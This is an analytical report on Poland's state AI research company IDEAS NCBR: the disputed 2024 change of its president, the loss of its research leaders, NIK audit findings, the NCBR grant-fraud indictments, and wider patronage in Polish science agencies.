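# What the IDEAS NCBR affair revealed about Polish AI and science policy

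## The institute, its parent agency and the 2024 dispute

IDEAS NCBR was a state-owned artificial intelligence research company in Warsaw. The National Centre for Research and Development (NCBR), the Polish state agency that funds applied research, created it in December 2020 and remained its only shareholder. In September 2024 its founding president, the computer scientist Piotr Sankowski, lost a contest for a second term to Grzegorz Borowik, who ran a department for AI in cybersecurity at NASK, another state research institute. All of the company's research leaders left over the next five months. The government meanwhile created a separate state body, the IDEAS Research Institute, and put Sankowski in charge of it. Another NCBR subsidiary absorbed the original company in December 2025.

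Some critics saw the change of president as political patronage, while the science ministry defended it as the result of a fair competition. The state auditor, the Supreme Audit Office (NIK), later found fault with how NCBR had planned and supervised the company. The fullest official account is NIK's *Wystąpienie pokontrolne* (2026), a post-audit statement to NCBR's director. Auditors from NIK's Białystok office signed it in July 2025, and an internal review panel amended it in January 2026.

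### NCBR and its companies

NCBR gives grants to firms and research teams for work meant to produce a usable product or process. Between 2014 and 2024 it signed about 9,500 grant agreements worth almost PLN 47 billion (roughly €11 billion), much of it EU money. A government minister supervises the agency and appoints its director after a competition.

Over those eleven years, ministers appointed a director of NCBR six times and an acting director six times. NIK found that only one of the nine contests for the post followed the normal end of a term. Responsibility for the agency passed from the science minister to the minister for regional development in August 2022 and returned in March 2024. After the 2022 transfer, the regional development minister dismissed twelve members of NCBR's advisory council just as the terms of fifteen others were running out, which left three people on a body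 with 32 seats. The minister filled the vacancies the following January.

A 2017 amendment to the law on NCBR allowed the agency to set up companies, and it came to own four. NCBR+ supplied the agency with staff and services. The NCBR Investment Fund bought stakes, alongside private investors, in firms that were turning research results into products. By the end of 2024 it had invested PLN 75 million, compared with the PLN 471 million in its original annual plans. Akces, an accelerator founded in December 2021, was supposed to pick promising start-ups and give them grants, mentors and sometimes capital. It met none of its targets in 2022, its first year.

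The fourth company was IDEAS NCBR. NCBR appointed its supervisory board of three to five people, whose most important task was to choose the president. The company's founding act provided for the board from November 2021, but NCBR did not fill the seats until 2022. Turnover was high here too, and NIK counted fourteen people who had sat on the board by April 2025.

### Why NCBR wanted an AI company

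NCBR usually works through grant programmes, which have end dates. When the money stops, the team often breaks up and its experience is lost. The agency's planners thought this was a poor way to build strength in AI, where Polish expertise was scattered across many institutions and the best people were leaving the country. A permanent company could keep a group together long enough to learn how to work with business. They wanted the company to become the national leader in commercialising AI research, which means turning it into income through licences, new firms or products in use. They assumed NCBR would have to keep paying for it.

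Jerzy Małachowski, who became NCBR's acting director in March 2024 and its director that June, later gave the auditors a somewhat different account. He said that the pandemic had increased demand for AI specialists, that Polish firms could not find them, and that NCBR expected the teaching of AI to get worse. By his account, the company existed mainly to train young scientists. The founding act named both purposes, and the disagreement over which should take priority became central to the auditors' criticism.

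The company grew quickly, from 25 employees at the end of 2021 to 78 a year later and 163 at the end of 2023, when 120 of them worked on the scientific side. Many were doctoral students or researchers who had recently finished their doctorates, and NIK records that the company hired as many of these as it had planned. It set up two research groups in 2021, a third in 2022, and a fourth in 2023 along with seven smaller independent teams. Sankowski led one of the groups, which worked on intelligent algorithms and learned data structures, which store and find data by using machine learning to predict where an item will be. The company also started a Warsaw unit of ELLIS, a European network of AI laboratories. A scientific council of eight outside researchers gave opinions on the choice of group leaders and the quality of their work.

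### The Fast Track scandal

While the company was growing, its owner, NCBR, came under scrutiny over a grant contest it had run in 2022, called "Fast Track – Digital Innovations". On 23 February 2023, Poland's Central Anti-Corruption Bureau announced that it was inspecting how NCBR had decided to fund selected projects in that contest (CBA, 2023).

By then the agency had a new head. Paweł Kuch, its acting director, had left on 8 February, when the six months that the law allows an acting director ran out. A selection commission had named a candidate for permanent director the day before, but the minister never appointed the candidate, who withdrew in July, citing the long wait. Jacek Orzeł instead ran the agency as acting director for two periods separated by one day in August. NIK concluded that this broke the law on NCBR. The ministry's lawyers had argued that the six-month limit applied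 to each acting director separately and did not rule out appointing another.

In October 2023, NIK's auditors reported that NCBR had violated the statute governing EU cohesion funds, both in preparing the contest's call for applications and in selecting projects. The agency had also ignored the contest's rules and its own internal procedures. NIK's *NCBR billions spent with no effect for innovations* describes a project that qualified for funding even though it exceeded the EUR 20 million limit and should have been rejected at once. The auditors warned of corruption risks inside the agency, and the EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, began to look into the matter.

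The regional prosecutor's office in Warsaw opened a criminal investigation in March 2024 after a notification from the auditors. The investigation also covers BRIdge Alfa, an older NCBR programme that channelled grants through investment funds. The prosecutors filed a first indictment in January 2026, against 33 people. They accuse the group of obtaining almost PLN 5 million from NCBR between June 2022 and January 2024, and of trying to obtain almost PLN 43 million.

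A second indictment, against eight people, followed in June 2026. According to TVN24's *Chcieli wyłudzić ponad 36 milionów złotych. Nowy akt oskarżenia w aferze NCBiR*, the alleged scheme used firms fronted by straw men, which signed grant and investment agreements through Scitech Fund, did no research, and passed the money on under false invoices or as wages. Members of the group then allegedly withdrew it in cash. Prosecutors say the group obtained almost PLN 3.5 million and sought almost PLN 36.5 million. One of the accused has pleaded guilty.

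At that point, 34 more suspects were still under investigation, among them a former deputy director of NCBR whom Polish media identify only as Hanna S. The best-known suspect is Jacek Żalek, a former member of parliament and a former deputy minister in the ministry that supervised NCBR from 2022 to 2024. Officers detained him in May 2026. He had alleged threats, a conspiracy, a rigged inspection and fabricated evidence at the agency. Wirtualna Polska's *Żalek alarmował o wielkiej aferze w NCBR. Prokuratura umorzyła wszystkie wątki* (2026) reported on 21 August that the prosecutors had examined and dropped all of these allegations, and had pointed out that Żalek himself faces serious charges. The European Public Prosecutor's Office is running a separate inquiry.

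None of the charges TVN24 describes involves IDEAS NCBR or its researchers. The only link on record between the company and the agency's former management is minor. The company billed a former NCBR director PLN 22,000 for the use of a flat between November 2022 and February 2023, then sued for the money.

However, the scandal did affect the conditions in which the company worked. A new coalition government took office in December 2023 and prepared to move NCBR back under the science ministry. On 13 February 2024, ahead of that transfer, the science minister asked that NCBR's companies take on no new activities that would cost money. The minister approved new capital for IDEAS NCBR a month later, but the company put off hiring three more group leaders, creating at least two more teams and recruiting new doctoral students. So its expansion had stopped several months before any vote on its president.

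### From the end of a term to a new institute

Sankowski's term expired at the end of June 2024. A vice-president ran the company through the summer, and Sankowski was one of the candidates for the vacant post. Some reports described the end of his term as a dismissal. TVP World, the English-language channel of Polish state television, wrote that he "was replaced without explanation in June 2024", but nobody replaced him that month. If somebody chose to remove him, they did so in September, through the contest.

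The supervisory board opened that contest on 19 July. Two people applied, Sankowski and Borowik, and the board chose Borowik on 25 September (IDEAS NCBR, 2024). The next day, Sankowski signed an agreement ending his employment. Borowik took office on 1 October. Besides his job at NASK, he had been a vice-dean at a private university in Warsaw, but he gave up that post when he joined the company.

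NCBR knew before the vote that the choice could lead to mass departures from the company. On 20 September, NCBR's director received messages from six of the leaders of the company's eleven groups and teams, and from five of the eight members of the scientific council, saying they saw no possibility of staying if the other candidate won.

Within days of the result, on 3 October, the digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, and the science minister, Dariusz Wieczorek, announced that they would create a new AI institute under Sankowski, to be fully operational by 1 January 2025. The promise was especially odd coming from Wieczorek, because his ministry had defended the contest as competitive and transparent, and it supervised the agency whose company had just turned Sankowski down.

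The cabinet adopted the regulation creating the IDEAS Research Institute on 25 February 2025, later than expected. In October 2024 the ministers had spoken of three ministries taking part, but the institute answers to two, digital affairs and defence. The government gave it PLN 20 million to get started, according to Polish Radio's *Poland launches new research institute to advance AI* (2025), and appointed Sankowski to lead it.

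### What became of the company

The first research leader resigned on 2 October 2024, Borowik's second day, and the last had left by 28 February 2025. Most did not leave immediately. Małachowski told the auditors that management only began receiving requests to end contracts in late November and December, after he, a deputy science minister and the research leaders discussed the company's future at a meeting on 18 November.

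The dates suggest that the new institute was not the main reason these people left. Six leaders had put their intention to leave in writing thirteen days before the ministers promised anything, and the new institute did not yet legally exist when the requests to leave arrived. At the end of February 2025, Polish Radio was still describing its recruitment of scientific leaders as about to begin. The ministers' promise may have made leaving easier, especially for the five leaders who had not signed the September warning. The auditors asked Małachowski whether the ministers' announcement explained why NCBR had not tried harder to keep the leaders.

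NIK held NCBR responsible, saying it should have either kept the research leaders or arranged an orderly replacement. Małachowski replied that hiring and keeping research leaders was the job of the company's management. The auditors answered that management could do little by then, because the leaders had tied their departure to the choice of president.

The institute also lost its scientific council. The council's term lapsed on 1 July 2024, before the contest opened, and NCBR did not renew it. The members later resigned anyway. In December the management decided there was no point in appointing a new council during the restructuring, and in February it suggested that a council of entrepreneurs might suit the company better.

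The company shrank from 135 employees at the end of 2024 to 90 at the end of March 2025. Its scientific staff fell from 120 at the end of 2023 to 93 a year later and then to 54. NIK concluded that the company had in practice lost the ability to carry out research. In April 2025 the company's president still told the auditors that it wanted to continue, perhaps with fewer, larger groups and a small team of coordinating experts in place of the departed leaders.

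On 31 March 2025 IDEAS NCBR set up a team to prepare a merger with Akces, the start-up accelerator. In May Borowik lost his post after less than eight months, and from 27 May the chair of the supervisory board temporarily did the president's work.

In July the board advertised for a successor, and the notice (IDEAS NCBR, 2025) shows that the job had shifted towards business management. Candidates needed practical knowledge of managing commercial companies and experience of restructuring them and changing their legal form. The notice listed familiarity with artificial intelligence as an additional asset, along with a degree in law or economics and a knowledge of English.

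The two management boards agreed the merger terms on 23 September 2025. IDEAS NCBR's *Merger Plan* (2025) lists Akces as the acquiring company and IDEAS NCBR as the acquired one. This arrangement seemed strange, since Akces had employed eight people in March and IDEAS NCBR ninety. Akces also had a limited record. It had cost PLN 17.8 million to run by then, and the auditors calculated that the state had spent PLN 2.8 million to deliver mentoring and a grant of PLN 300,000.

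Akces took over all of IDEAS NCBR's assets on 12 December 2025, according to a notice from the AI company, which ceased to exist as a separate firm. In 2026, Akces advertised for a vice-president for commercialisation (Akces NCBR, 2026) and, in a parallel notice, one for operations.

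## Was the change of president political?

Donald Tusk's coalition had governed for nine months when the supervisory board chose Borowik. Dariusz Wieczorek became science minister on 13 December 2023 (Polish Science, *Dariusz Wieczorek becomes Minister of Science*, 2023), and in June 2024 he appointed Małachowski director of NCBR (Science|Business, *NCBR*, 2024). The minister had therefore appointed the head of the agency that appointed the board members who voted on Sankowski. The dispute is over whether anyone used this chain of appointments to remove Sankowski.

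### Three explanations

The protests began within days of the vote. A group of researchers with grants from the European Research Council (ERC), which funds individual scientists based on the quality of their proposals, appealed to the government on Sankowski's behalf. On 3 October 2024, Ciemerych-Litwinienko, Dragan and Drobniak (2024) and 38 other winners of awards and scholarships from the weekly *Polityka* backed them in a letter to Tusk and Wieczorek. Most of the letter concerned the budget of the National Science Centre (NCN), which funds basic research. In one paragraph, the signatories objected to Sankowski's defeat, asked the two men to explain and reverse it, and called his departure a bad signal to anyone planning a scientific career in Poland.

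The letter's signatories objected that Sankowski had lost the contest and that they had heard no good reason for it, but they did not accuse a political party of fixing it. Sankowski similarly told Polish media that the company's team leaders were "outraged by the result of this competition", as TVP World reported. The Sobieski Institute, a think tank, supported a petition in which AI researchers and enthusiasts asked the prime minister to explain the personnel changes (Instytut Sobieskiego's *Zarząd IS popiera petycję*). The IT industry chamber, PIIT (2024), linked the crisis at the company with the dismissal of Alicja Bachmatiuk at the Łukasiewicz Research Network, the state's network of applied research institutes, and called both a worrying sign of how Poland ran its main research bodies.

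The ministry defended the contest as competitive and transparent, and a deputy minister also pointed to the company's losses. Małachowski told the auditors that Sankowski's mandate had expired, that the company needed a president, and that its founding act left the choice to the supervisory board.

A third explanation puts less weight on this particular vote and holds that Polish ministers treat the top posts in research as theirs to fill, whichever party is in power. Maciej Chorowski, who ran NCBR from 2016 to 2019, wrote in an open letter to the president of the Polish Academy of Sciences that the agency had to stop being "political spoils" (Chorowski, 2025). He said the regional development ministry had treated it almost as a feudal fief, and that the agency had deteriorated further after returning to the science ministry. He also complained that each government drops its predecessor's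 plans, so technology paid for by NCBR goes unused.

Chorowski is not a neutral witness. He took over the agency five months after the Law and Justice party (PiS) came to power in 2015, and he was later dismissed. His letter also does not discuss IDEAS NCBR. But others have also described the pattern he describes. Fundacja Batorego's *Stanowiska publiczne jako łup polityczny* describes a PiS government replacing senior officials, court presidents, school superintendents and the boards of state companies almost simultaneously, and abandoning competitive recruitment for managers in some sectors.

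### How the board ran the contest

The board approved the selection criteria on 18 July 2024 and published them the next day. It did not settle the interview questions and scoring system until 9 September, seven weeks into the contest. According to NIK, the questions covered the candidates' plans for the company and their experience of leading a team and changing an organisation. None were about how a candidate would keep the research leaders or work with the scientific council.

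Małachowski told the auditors that the board was responsible for the criteria, but the board's former chair testified that Małachowski had seen the questions and changed them. NCBR's corporate governance rules also required the board to agree any change in the company's management with NCBR beforehand. So NCBR had two opportunities to raise the question of the research leaders, and the second came after it had received their warning on 20 September.

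The chair resigned on 23 September, two days before the vote. NIK's account of the contest gives no reason. He had wanted the record to show each candidate's points for each answer, which he thought would make the assessment more objective.

The remaining board members planned a secret ballot on two resolutions, one for each candidate. NCBR's lawyer for company matters approved the method. On 25 September the agency confirmed that the board should pass a resolution once it had assessed the candidates, and the board voted the same day.

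Nobody minuted or recorded the candidates' interviews. The protocol contained no scores, no ranking and no reasons for the choice. It also lacked the assessment of the candidates that NCBR's governance rules required. NCBR told NIK's auditors that it saw nothing irregular. It said each member had scored the candidates individually, using the board's criteria, and had voted accordingly, and that one candidate had won the necessary majority. NIK replied that leaving out the assessment and the scores had made the appointment less transparent.

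NCBR also played down the research leaders' warning as an unsigned Word file with untidy scans of emails. The auditors pointed out that the file ended with the names of four members of the scientific council, and that the emails came from the addresses of the people concerned. If NCBR doubted that they were genuine, it could have asked before the vote.

NIK went further and said NCBR could have prevented the departures by taking the warning into account during the selection. That is harder to defend, because an outsider has little chance of winning a contest if the incumbent's colleagues can decide it by threatening to leave. The board could have avoided this problem by asking both candidates how they would keep the research teams together. It could then have judged Borowik's answer, and the research leaders might have had something to negotiate over.

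On research record alone, Sankowski's supporters had a strong case. He had won four ERC grants by 2023. The company's notice about Borowik (IDEAS NCBR) lists more than a hundred publications, an academic textbook and postdoctoral placements in Auckland and Las Vegas, but no ERC grant. But the board was choosing the president of a company with well over a hundred employees, and it had asked mostly about management. It may have had good reasons to prefer Borowik's answers, but outsiders cannot tell without scores or minutes.

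NIK's account of the contest mentions no instruction from a party or a minister to choose Borowik, and it does not suggest that Borowik did anything improper. It does show that a minister's appointee changed the interview questions, and that his agency then accepted the result without the assessment its own rules required. This is weak evidence of patronage. The ministry's defence is only half right, because the contest was competitive, with two applicants and a board vote on both, but not transparent.

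NCBR knew how to keep better records. In June and July 2024 it held contests for its own deputy directors, and the ministry then inspected those contests. Ministerstwo Nauki i Szkolnictwa Wyższego's *Sprawozdanie z kontroli w Narodowym Centrum Badań i Rozwoju* (2024) shows that the commission for the senior post scored five candidates on professional experience, from 83.4 points down to 43.2. The commission kept signed minutes of all three meetings and let a trade union representative observe. The inspectors still listed eleven faults across the two contests, including careless addition of points and a failure to check candidates' identities. NCBR asked the ministry to amend the report.

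An act of parliament and a ministerial regulation govern the contests for NCBR's director and deputies. Only the founding act, NCBR's internal rules and the board's case-by-case decisions governed the selection of its AI company's president. As a result, inspectors could recount the points for a deputy director, but the auditors had no scores to check for the head of a company that had cost PLN 83 million by March 2025.

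### Who lasts at NCBR

The third explanation is easier to test because appointment dates are public. The table lists the main changes at NCBR and Łukasiewicz alongside events in government.

| Date | In government | At NCBR | At Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–April 2016 | PiS had taken office in November 2015 | Krzysztof Kurzydłowski leaves, Chorowski takes over | Not yet founded |
| April 2019 | No change of party | Chorowski leaves, Wojciech Kamieniecki takes over | Piotr Dardziński becomes the first president |
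| February 2022 | No change of party | Kamieniecki leaves, Remigiusz Kopoczek takes over | No change |
| August 2022 | NCBR moves to the regional development minister | Kopoczek leaves, Kuch takes over | No change |
| February 2023 | No change of party | Kuch leaves, Orzeł takes over | Dardziński leaves, Andrzej Dybczyński takes over |
| March 2024 | The new coalition returns NCBR to the science minister | Orzeł leaves, Małachowski takes over | Dybczyński leaves, Hubert Cichocki takes over |

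The new party in power brought new leaders to both institutions, within two days of each other, in March 2024. But most of the turnover at NCBR happened while PiS governed without interruption. Moving the agency between ministers of the same government could be as disruptive as an election. Kopoczek, for instance, had been acting director since February 2022 but was full director for only four weeks, and left a week after the agency moved to another ministry.

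According to NIK, eight of the contests for NCBR director since 2014 did not follow the normal end of a term. Three followed resignations, two followed dismissals by the minister, and three repeated contests that had ended without an appointment. Ministers still appointed six of the seven candidates whom the selection commissions named. The exception was the winner of the February 2023 contest. NCBR had no properly appointed director from 9 August 2022 to 30 September 2023.

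Orzeł finally became director on 1 October 2023, two weeks before the parliamentary election. The post carries a four-year term. Science|Business' *Audit uncovers ‘corruption mechanisms’ at Polish research funding agency* reported that the agency, under attack that month over the Fast Track contest, called itself an "apolitical institution" and objected to its use in an election campaign. The next government had a new director in place within months. Orzeł held the post until noon on 7 March 2024, the day the science minister regained control of NCBR, and his first deputy lost his job the same day.

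The supervisory boards of the agency's companies turned over at a similar rate. By April 2025 eleven people had sat on the board of Akces, eighteen on that of the NCBR Investment Fund and twenty on that of NCBR+, though each had only three to five seats. Candidates need a favourable opinion from a council in the prime minister's chancellery. In January 2024 the council rejected NCBR's candidates for Akces, whose board then lacked a quorum from February until June.

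Constant turnover causes practical problems. Chorowski says he introduced visits to applicants' premises to weed out shell companies, over the objections of ministries that wanted EU money spent faster. By his account, the agency returned to its old practices after his dismissal, and the scandal of 2023 followed. He has an obvious interest in this account, but the Fast Track affair makes it believable that such checks had weakened.

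The third explanation fits NCBR better than it fits the AI company. Sankowski served out his term and then lost a contest, a much more orderly exit than most of NCBR's directors had. NCBR's history still helps explain why so many scientists distrusted the result. It also makes the government's remedy look awkward. The protesters had asked politicians to overturn a company board's decision, and ministers instead promised Sankowski an institute that did not yet exist. His new post was therefore much more clearly the result of a political decision than Borowik's was.

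### The purge that may not have been one

The minister played a more direct role at Łukasiewicz, dismissing the network's president, Dybczyński. NIK's *Funkcjonowanie Sieci Badawczej Łukasiewicz* shows that Dybczyński had been president for less than thirteen months when Cichocki replaced him on 6 March 2024. The network's president appoints and dismisses the heads of its institutes, and many of them left over the next year.

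Przemysław Czarnek, the education and science minister in the previous government, asked the new government how many institute heads Cichocki had removed and on whose orders. Marcin Kulasek, who had by then succeeded Wieczorek as minister, listed ten directors and fourteen deputies in his reply, *Odpowiedź na interpelację nr 8973* (Kulasek, 2025). Eleven of the 24 had resigned. Two deputies had become directors, and two had moved to deputy posts with different duties. Five had lost their posts under the ordinary rules of the labour code, four of them at the request of their institute's director. Cichocki had removed the remaining four for unlawful or wasteful conduct or for serious breaches of duty.

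The breakdown by legal grounds suggests a purge less strongly than the total does, but it doesn't show how many of the eleven resigned under pressure. Kulasek said, correctly, that the law gave ministers no part in such decisions, but the minister chooses the person who makes them.

Łukasiewicz has also sued a former president and two former vice-presidents for PLN 788,336, mostly severance and notice pay that it says they should never have received. In its audit of the ministry, NIK judged ministers' supervision of the network inadequate from 2019 to mid-2024, a period covering both governments.

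### The National Science Centre

While Czarnek was minister, his ministry announced plans to abolish NCN. Forty-nine ERC grant holders, including Sankowski, objected in *List otwarty do Prezydenta i Premiera RP w sprawie Narodowego Centrum Nauki* (Achinger, Bogdziewicz, Bojańczyk et al., 2023). They described NCN as politically independent and run by scientists, and some of them had moved back to Poland because it existed. The agency survived, and two of the signatories, Urszula Stachewicz and Michał Tomza, later signed the award winners' letter about Sankowski.

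A narrower dispute broke out under the new government in June 2026. The council of NCN, made up of 24 scientists, divides NCN's money between fields and picks the experts who judge applications. The minister chooses the council from a list of at least 24 candidates, drawn up by a five-member team that screens nominations. The minister also appoints this team, for four years. After Kulasek appointed a new team that spring, the Foundation for Polish Science protested that the team's members had never won, carried out or assessed competitive research grants (Fundacja na rzecz Nauki Polskiej (2026)). The foundation accepted the minister's right to appoint the team and accused nobody of bad faith, but argued that whoever draws up the list largely decides who can join the council.

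The ministry replied that the appointments were lawful and that the law does not require experience of NCN grants. This was a partial answer because, as Nauka w Polsce's *Naukowcy wytykają brak doświadczenia zespołu powołanego przez ministra* (2026) explains, the law does call for people with an internationally recognised research record, and critics said the team lacked that too. They also raised possible conflicts of interest between team members and the ministry's leadership. The ministry said it examined such questions case by case.

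In late November, Kulasek appointed twelve new council members, half the total, from the team's list (Nauka w Polsce's *Połówkowe powołanie 12 naukowców do Rady Narodowego Centrum Nauki* (2026)). One of them, Krzysztof Fic, holds an ERC grant and signed the 2023 letter in defence of NCN. His selection counts against the idea that the minister wanted only outsiders or loyalists, though it does not settle the argument about the team's competence. The new council is due to first meet on 22 December.

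### Changes to the rules

Most of the changes since 2024 have been internal. In November 2024 Cichocki issued an order setting rules for appointing the heads of Łukasiewicz institutes, and he later used a selection commission to find a candidate for director of the Institute of Aviation. His order has less protection than an act of parliament. The auditors recommended that NCBR keep all seats on its companies' boards filled, follow its own procedures and consider the effect on staff when choosing managers.

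None of this limits the minister's powers. Following NIK's advice would at least have produced a record of why the board preferred Borowik, which many of the protesters had asked for. At NCN, where the dispute is about the law itself, the minister still appoints the team that draws up the list, and the minister then chooses from it.

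## Scientific papers or products: what the institute was paid to deliver

Whether Sankowski had run the company well depended on what it was for. NIK held that it existed to turn research into products and income, and criticised NCBR for planning so little of either. Małachowski saw the company mainly as a place to train scientists, and told the auditors that its research would take decades to reach the market. The award winners who defended Sankowski also treated it as a scientific institution.

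### A founding act with two purposes

The law on NCBR allows its companies to commercialise research, put it to use or pay for applied research, meaning research aimed at new products or processes. The founding act gave the company five of the agency's legal tasks. Four of them matched these permitted activities, and the other, which the act listed first, was to support the development of researchers. NIK argued that the order in the law, which lists commercialisation first, mattered more than the order in the founding act. It also argued that the law gave NCBR's companies no role in training scientists for research other than applied research.

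Małachowski relied on a different clause of the founding act, which made the company a "research and knowledge-dissemination organisation". EU state-aid rules use this category for bodies whose work is mainly non-economic. He took it to mean teaching, open software and publications. The auditors pointed out that the same rules let such a body do applied research and transfer technology to firms, provided it reinvests what it earns.

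The auditors have the better legal case. The company had also publicly accepted both purposes while Sankowski ran it. In September 2021 IDEAS NCBR named training researchers as one of its main goals, but wanted them "focused on the practical application" of their results. IDEAS NCBR's *Who we are* likewise promised to educate scientists who would later commercialise their algorithms. But the legal provisions that NIK cites set no amounts or deadlines, so NCBR had to set them in its plans for the company.

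### What the money produced

Running the company cost PLN 83.5 million through the end of March 2025. The table gives NIK's figures for each full year. The first row includes the last nine days of 2020.

| Year | Operating costs (PLN million) | Loss (PLN million) | Costs as a share of the final budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 56% |
| 2022 | 10.6 | 9.9 | 71% |
| 2023 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 87% |
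| 2024 | 35.0 | 34.9 | 83% |

The company's losses mainly reflected how NCBR funded it. The agency paid in capital, which does not count as revenue, so almost everything the company spent appeared in its accounts as a loss. NCBR had expected losses of between PLN 40.0 million and PLN 81.3 million a year from 2023 to 2028, and the company lost less in 2023 and 2024 than NCBR had budgeted for. A deputy science minister nevertheless cited the 2023 loss against the company. Małachowski, whose agency answered to the same ministry, told the auditors that making a profit was not the company's aim.

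It is fairer to ask what the company produced with the money. By the end of 2024 its researchers had produced about 130 papers, including 12 published in 2022 and 49 in 2023. This was 64% of the target for publications and conferences. The company had earned nothing from licences or from spin-outs, which are firms set up to sell a research result. According to NIK, it had not begun experimental development, in which a team builds and tests something close to a product.

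The company did better at raising outside money than the value of its rejected bids suggests. It made 47 bids for funding from sources other than NCBR, worth PLN 161.4 million. Funders rejected only 26 of them, but these were worth PLN 146.1 million, or 91% of the total. About three-fifths of the rejected amount consisted of a PLN 57.0 million application to Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, and PLN 29.9 million sought from the Foundation for Polish Science. The company's income from outside sources reached PLN 7.6 million by the end of 2024, 87% of what NCBR had planned.

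### NIK's 0.7 per cent

NIK's main criticism was of the company's plan to the end of 2028, which NCBR adopted in July 2023. Only two of the plan's 26 goals measured commercialisation. One was to earn at least PLN 3 million from licences or spin-outs, and the other was to put three of the company's AI systems fully into use. NIK calculated that the PLN 3 million was 0.7% of the PLN 428 million of public money that it said the state planned to invest.

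The auditors' report gives several totals for the planned spending, from PLN 393.9 million of new capital to PLN 482 million of costs, and some of the sums in its footnotes do not add up. These discrepancies hardly matter, because dividing by any of the totals gives between 0.6% and 0.8%. The calculation also leaves out grants, which is a bigger weakness. NCBR expected grants and commercialisation together to bring in PLN 75.4 million by 2028, about 16% of the costs it planned from 2023 onwards.

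Counting goals is also a crude test, since one demanding target can matter more than ten easy ones, but these two were easy. NCBR planned to have eighteen research groups and teams by 2028, and the first goal could have been met even if fifteen of them put nothing into use. The income goal was loosely worded. The company could arguably have met it with the estimated value of its shares in a spin-out, even if nobody had bought them.

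NCBR's original plan, from November 2020, was more ambitious. It called for at least two licences, five start-ups, two joint research groups with industry and 25 documented cases of the company's work affecting the Polish economy, all within five years. By July 2023 the company had achieved none of these, and NCBR dropped them from the new plan, which described the company as closer to a research institute than to a research and development centre.

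NCBR itself rewrote the targets to suit what the company was already doing, and the agency's advisory council approved the change. The company therefore did not depart from its purpose without its owner's knowledge. Sankowski shares some of the responsibility because he took part in the council's discussion of the plan, but he can fairly reply that the company was working towards the goals its owner had set.

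### How long research takes to pay off

Małachowski's main defence was that the company had concentrated on basic research. He said that in any field such work takes 10 to 15 years to reach development and patent applications, and another 10 to reach the market. On that timetable, nobody should have expected products from a company founded in December 2020.

NIK answered him by citing the company's own documents. The 2020 plan described research on technologies that could become crucial within three to five years and reserved only 20% of the research groups for basic research. In December 2024 the company adopted a strategy that gave its independent teams up to five years to deliver a finished product. The auditors added that if the company had done only basic research, then after four years it had not begun the applied work set out in its founding act.

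The 20–25 year estimate is a poor guide to AI. Małachowski took the first part from a European Commission publication that used American data, and an average across fields doesn't show the large differences between, say, drugs and software. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, first appeared in a 2017 paper, and ChatGPT was on sale to the public within six years.

The deadline is a stronger point in the company's favour. NIK based its verdict on figures up to March 2025, when the five years in the original plan had nine months left to run and the 2023 plan had more than three years. The auditors had good reason to criticise the lack of any visible path to a product, but less reason to treat the missing income as a final result. Their own wording was more careful, saying that the record put the company's goals in doubt.

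### The spending freeze

The company also lost time because of ministry decisions. On 16 October 2023, the day after the parliamentary election, the education and science ministry, still under the outgoing government, wrote to NCBR to halt planning for its companies' activities under the 2024 grant. In February 2024 the new science minister asked the companies to avoid new costs, which extended the stoppage.

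The company had planned to start work in 2024 towards its three deployments. According to NIK, it suspended this work at first because it lacked money and NCBR had passed on the minister's request, and later because the research leaders were leaving. The auditors accepted that the freeze had contributed to the lack of commercial results.

It cannot explain the years before. The company spent less than its budget in every year from 2021 to 2023, and its owner, NCBR, did not monitor it closely and never used its right to inspect it during that time. When NCBR completed an audit in April 2024, it found that commercialisation might cost several times the revenue it brought in, and concluded that the company should present plans for earning more.

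### Good science and the money for it

NIK counted 130 papers but did not assess their quality, so they could include several important results or none. Grant decisions are a better guide to quality because outside experts read the proposals, but those experts also weigh budgets and partners, and the largest competitions reject most applicants. Sankowski's ERC grants are better evidence of the quality of his own research than of the work of 120 scientific staff. To find out whether it had paid for good research, the state could have asked computer scientists from abroad to read a sample of the papers.

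NIK said that every Polish university already did basic research with no practical use in mind, and that people should expect something different from NCBR and its companies. This division of labour is reasonable if basic research has enough money elsewhere. Many Polish scientists say it does not, and NCN's budget was the main complaint in the award winners' 2024 letter.

The complaint returned with the next year's budget. Poland Insight's *Polish Scientists Call for Budget Revision as Funding for Science in 2026* quotes Marek Konarzewski, president of the Polish Academy of Sciences, as saying that the small planned increase for science amounted to no real increase after inflation. Sankowski put government spending on science at 1.02% of GDP, down from 1.27% in 2005. These figures cover science in general, and both men lead institutions that depend on the state. Still, a shortage of money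 for basic research would give scientists a strong reason to do it wherever they could, even inside an agency meant for applied work. That may help explain why the company came to look so much like a research institute.

### The IDEAS Research Institute

The government could have settled the argument when it designed the new institute, but it promised the institute before assessing whether one was needed. Five weeks after ministers made the promise, Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji, the digital affairs ministry, set up a team to assess the need and gave it two months to report.

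The new body is a state research institute under a 2010 act, with no shareholder and no supervisory board. Rada Ministrów's *w sprawie utworzenia Instytutu Badawczego IDEAS* (2025), the cabinet regulation that created it, defines its scope as scientific work and the development of researchers. Its tasks include publishing research, adapting results for practical use, strengthening military cybersecurity and improving services for public administration. The regulation does not mention commercialisation. This is consistent with Małachowski's position, since nobody can accuse the institute of failing to sell licences. But the institute must still produce both papers and working systems, with no ranking between them, and the state has replaced private firms as its main customer.

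That customer has a lot of power. The institute's statute, in Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *w sprawie nadania statutu Instytutowi Badawczemu IDEAS* (2025), allows the digital affairs and defence ministers to each appoint and dismiss a deputy director and set that person's pay. Each minister also appoints five of the 25 members of the scientific council. Ten other seats go to the institute's staff. Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *zmieniające zarządzenie w sprawie nadania statutu Instytutowi Badawczemu IDEAS* (2026) reserved six of those ten for full-time researchers who are professors or hold the habilitation, a senior Polish degree above the doctorate.

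The director is closer to the politicians than the company's president was, because NCBR and the supervisory board no longer stand between them. At a new research institute, the supervising minister can simply name an acting director for up to six months (Kancelaria Sejmu, 2026).

Ministers can also tell the institute what to work on. Standerski (2025), a deputy digital affairs minister, told opposition members of parliament that the supervising minister may add a task to the institute's plan or assign one outside it. The ministry that commissions the work owns the results and decides whether to release them. Bejda (2025), a deputy defence minister, confirmed that this applies to military work and said that the institute was planning joint projects with the AI centre of Poland's cyber forces. Secrecy may be necessary for some of that work, but it fits badly with the open publication that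 Małachowski had described as the company's purpose.

The IT industry had a different objection. Two weeks before the cabinet adopted the regulation, PIIT (2025) warned that a single central institute contradicted the government's 2020 AI policy, which called for a network of independent institutions. PIIT also feared that the institute would draw leading scientists away from universities, and proposed a central body that would coordinate the network instead of running its own projects.

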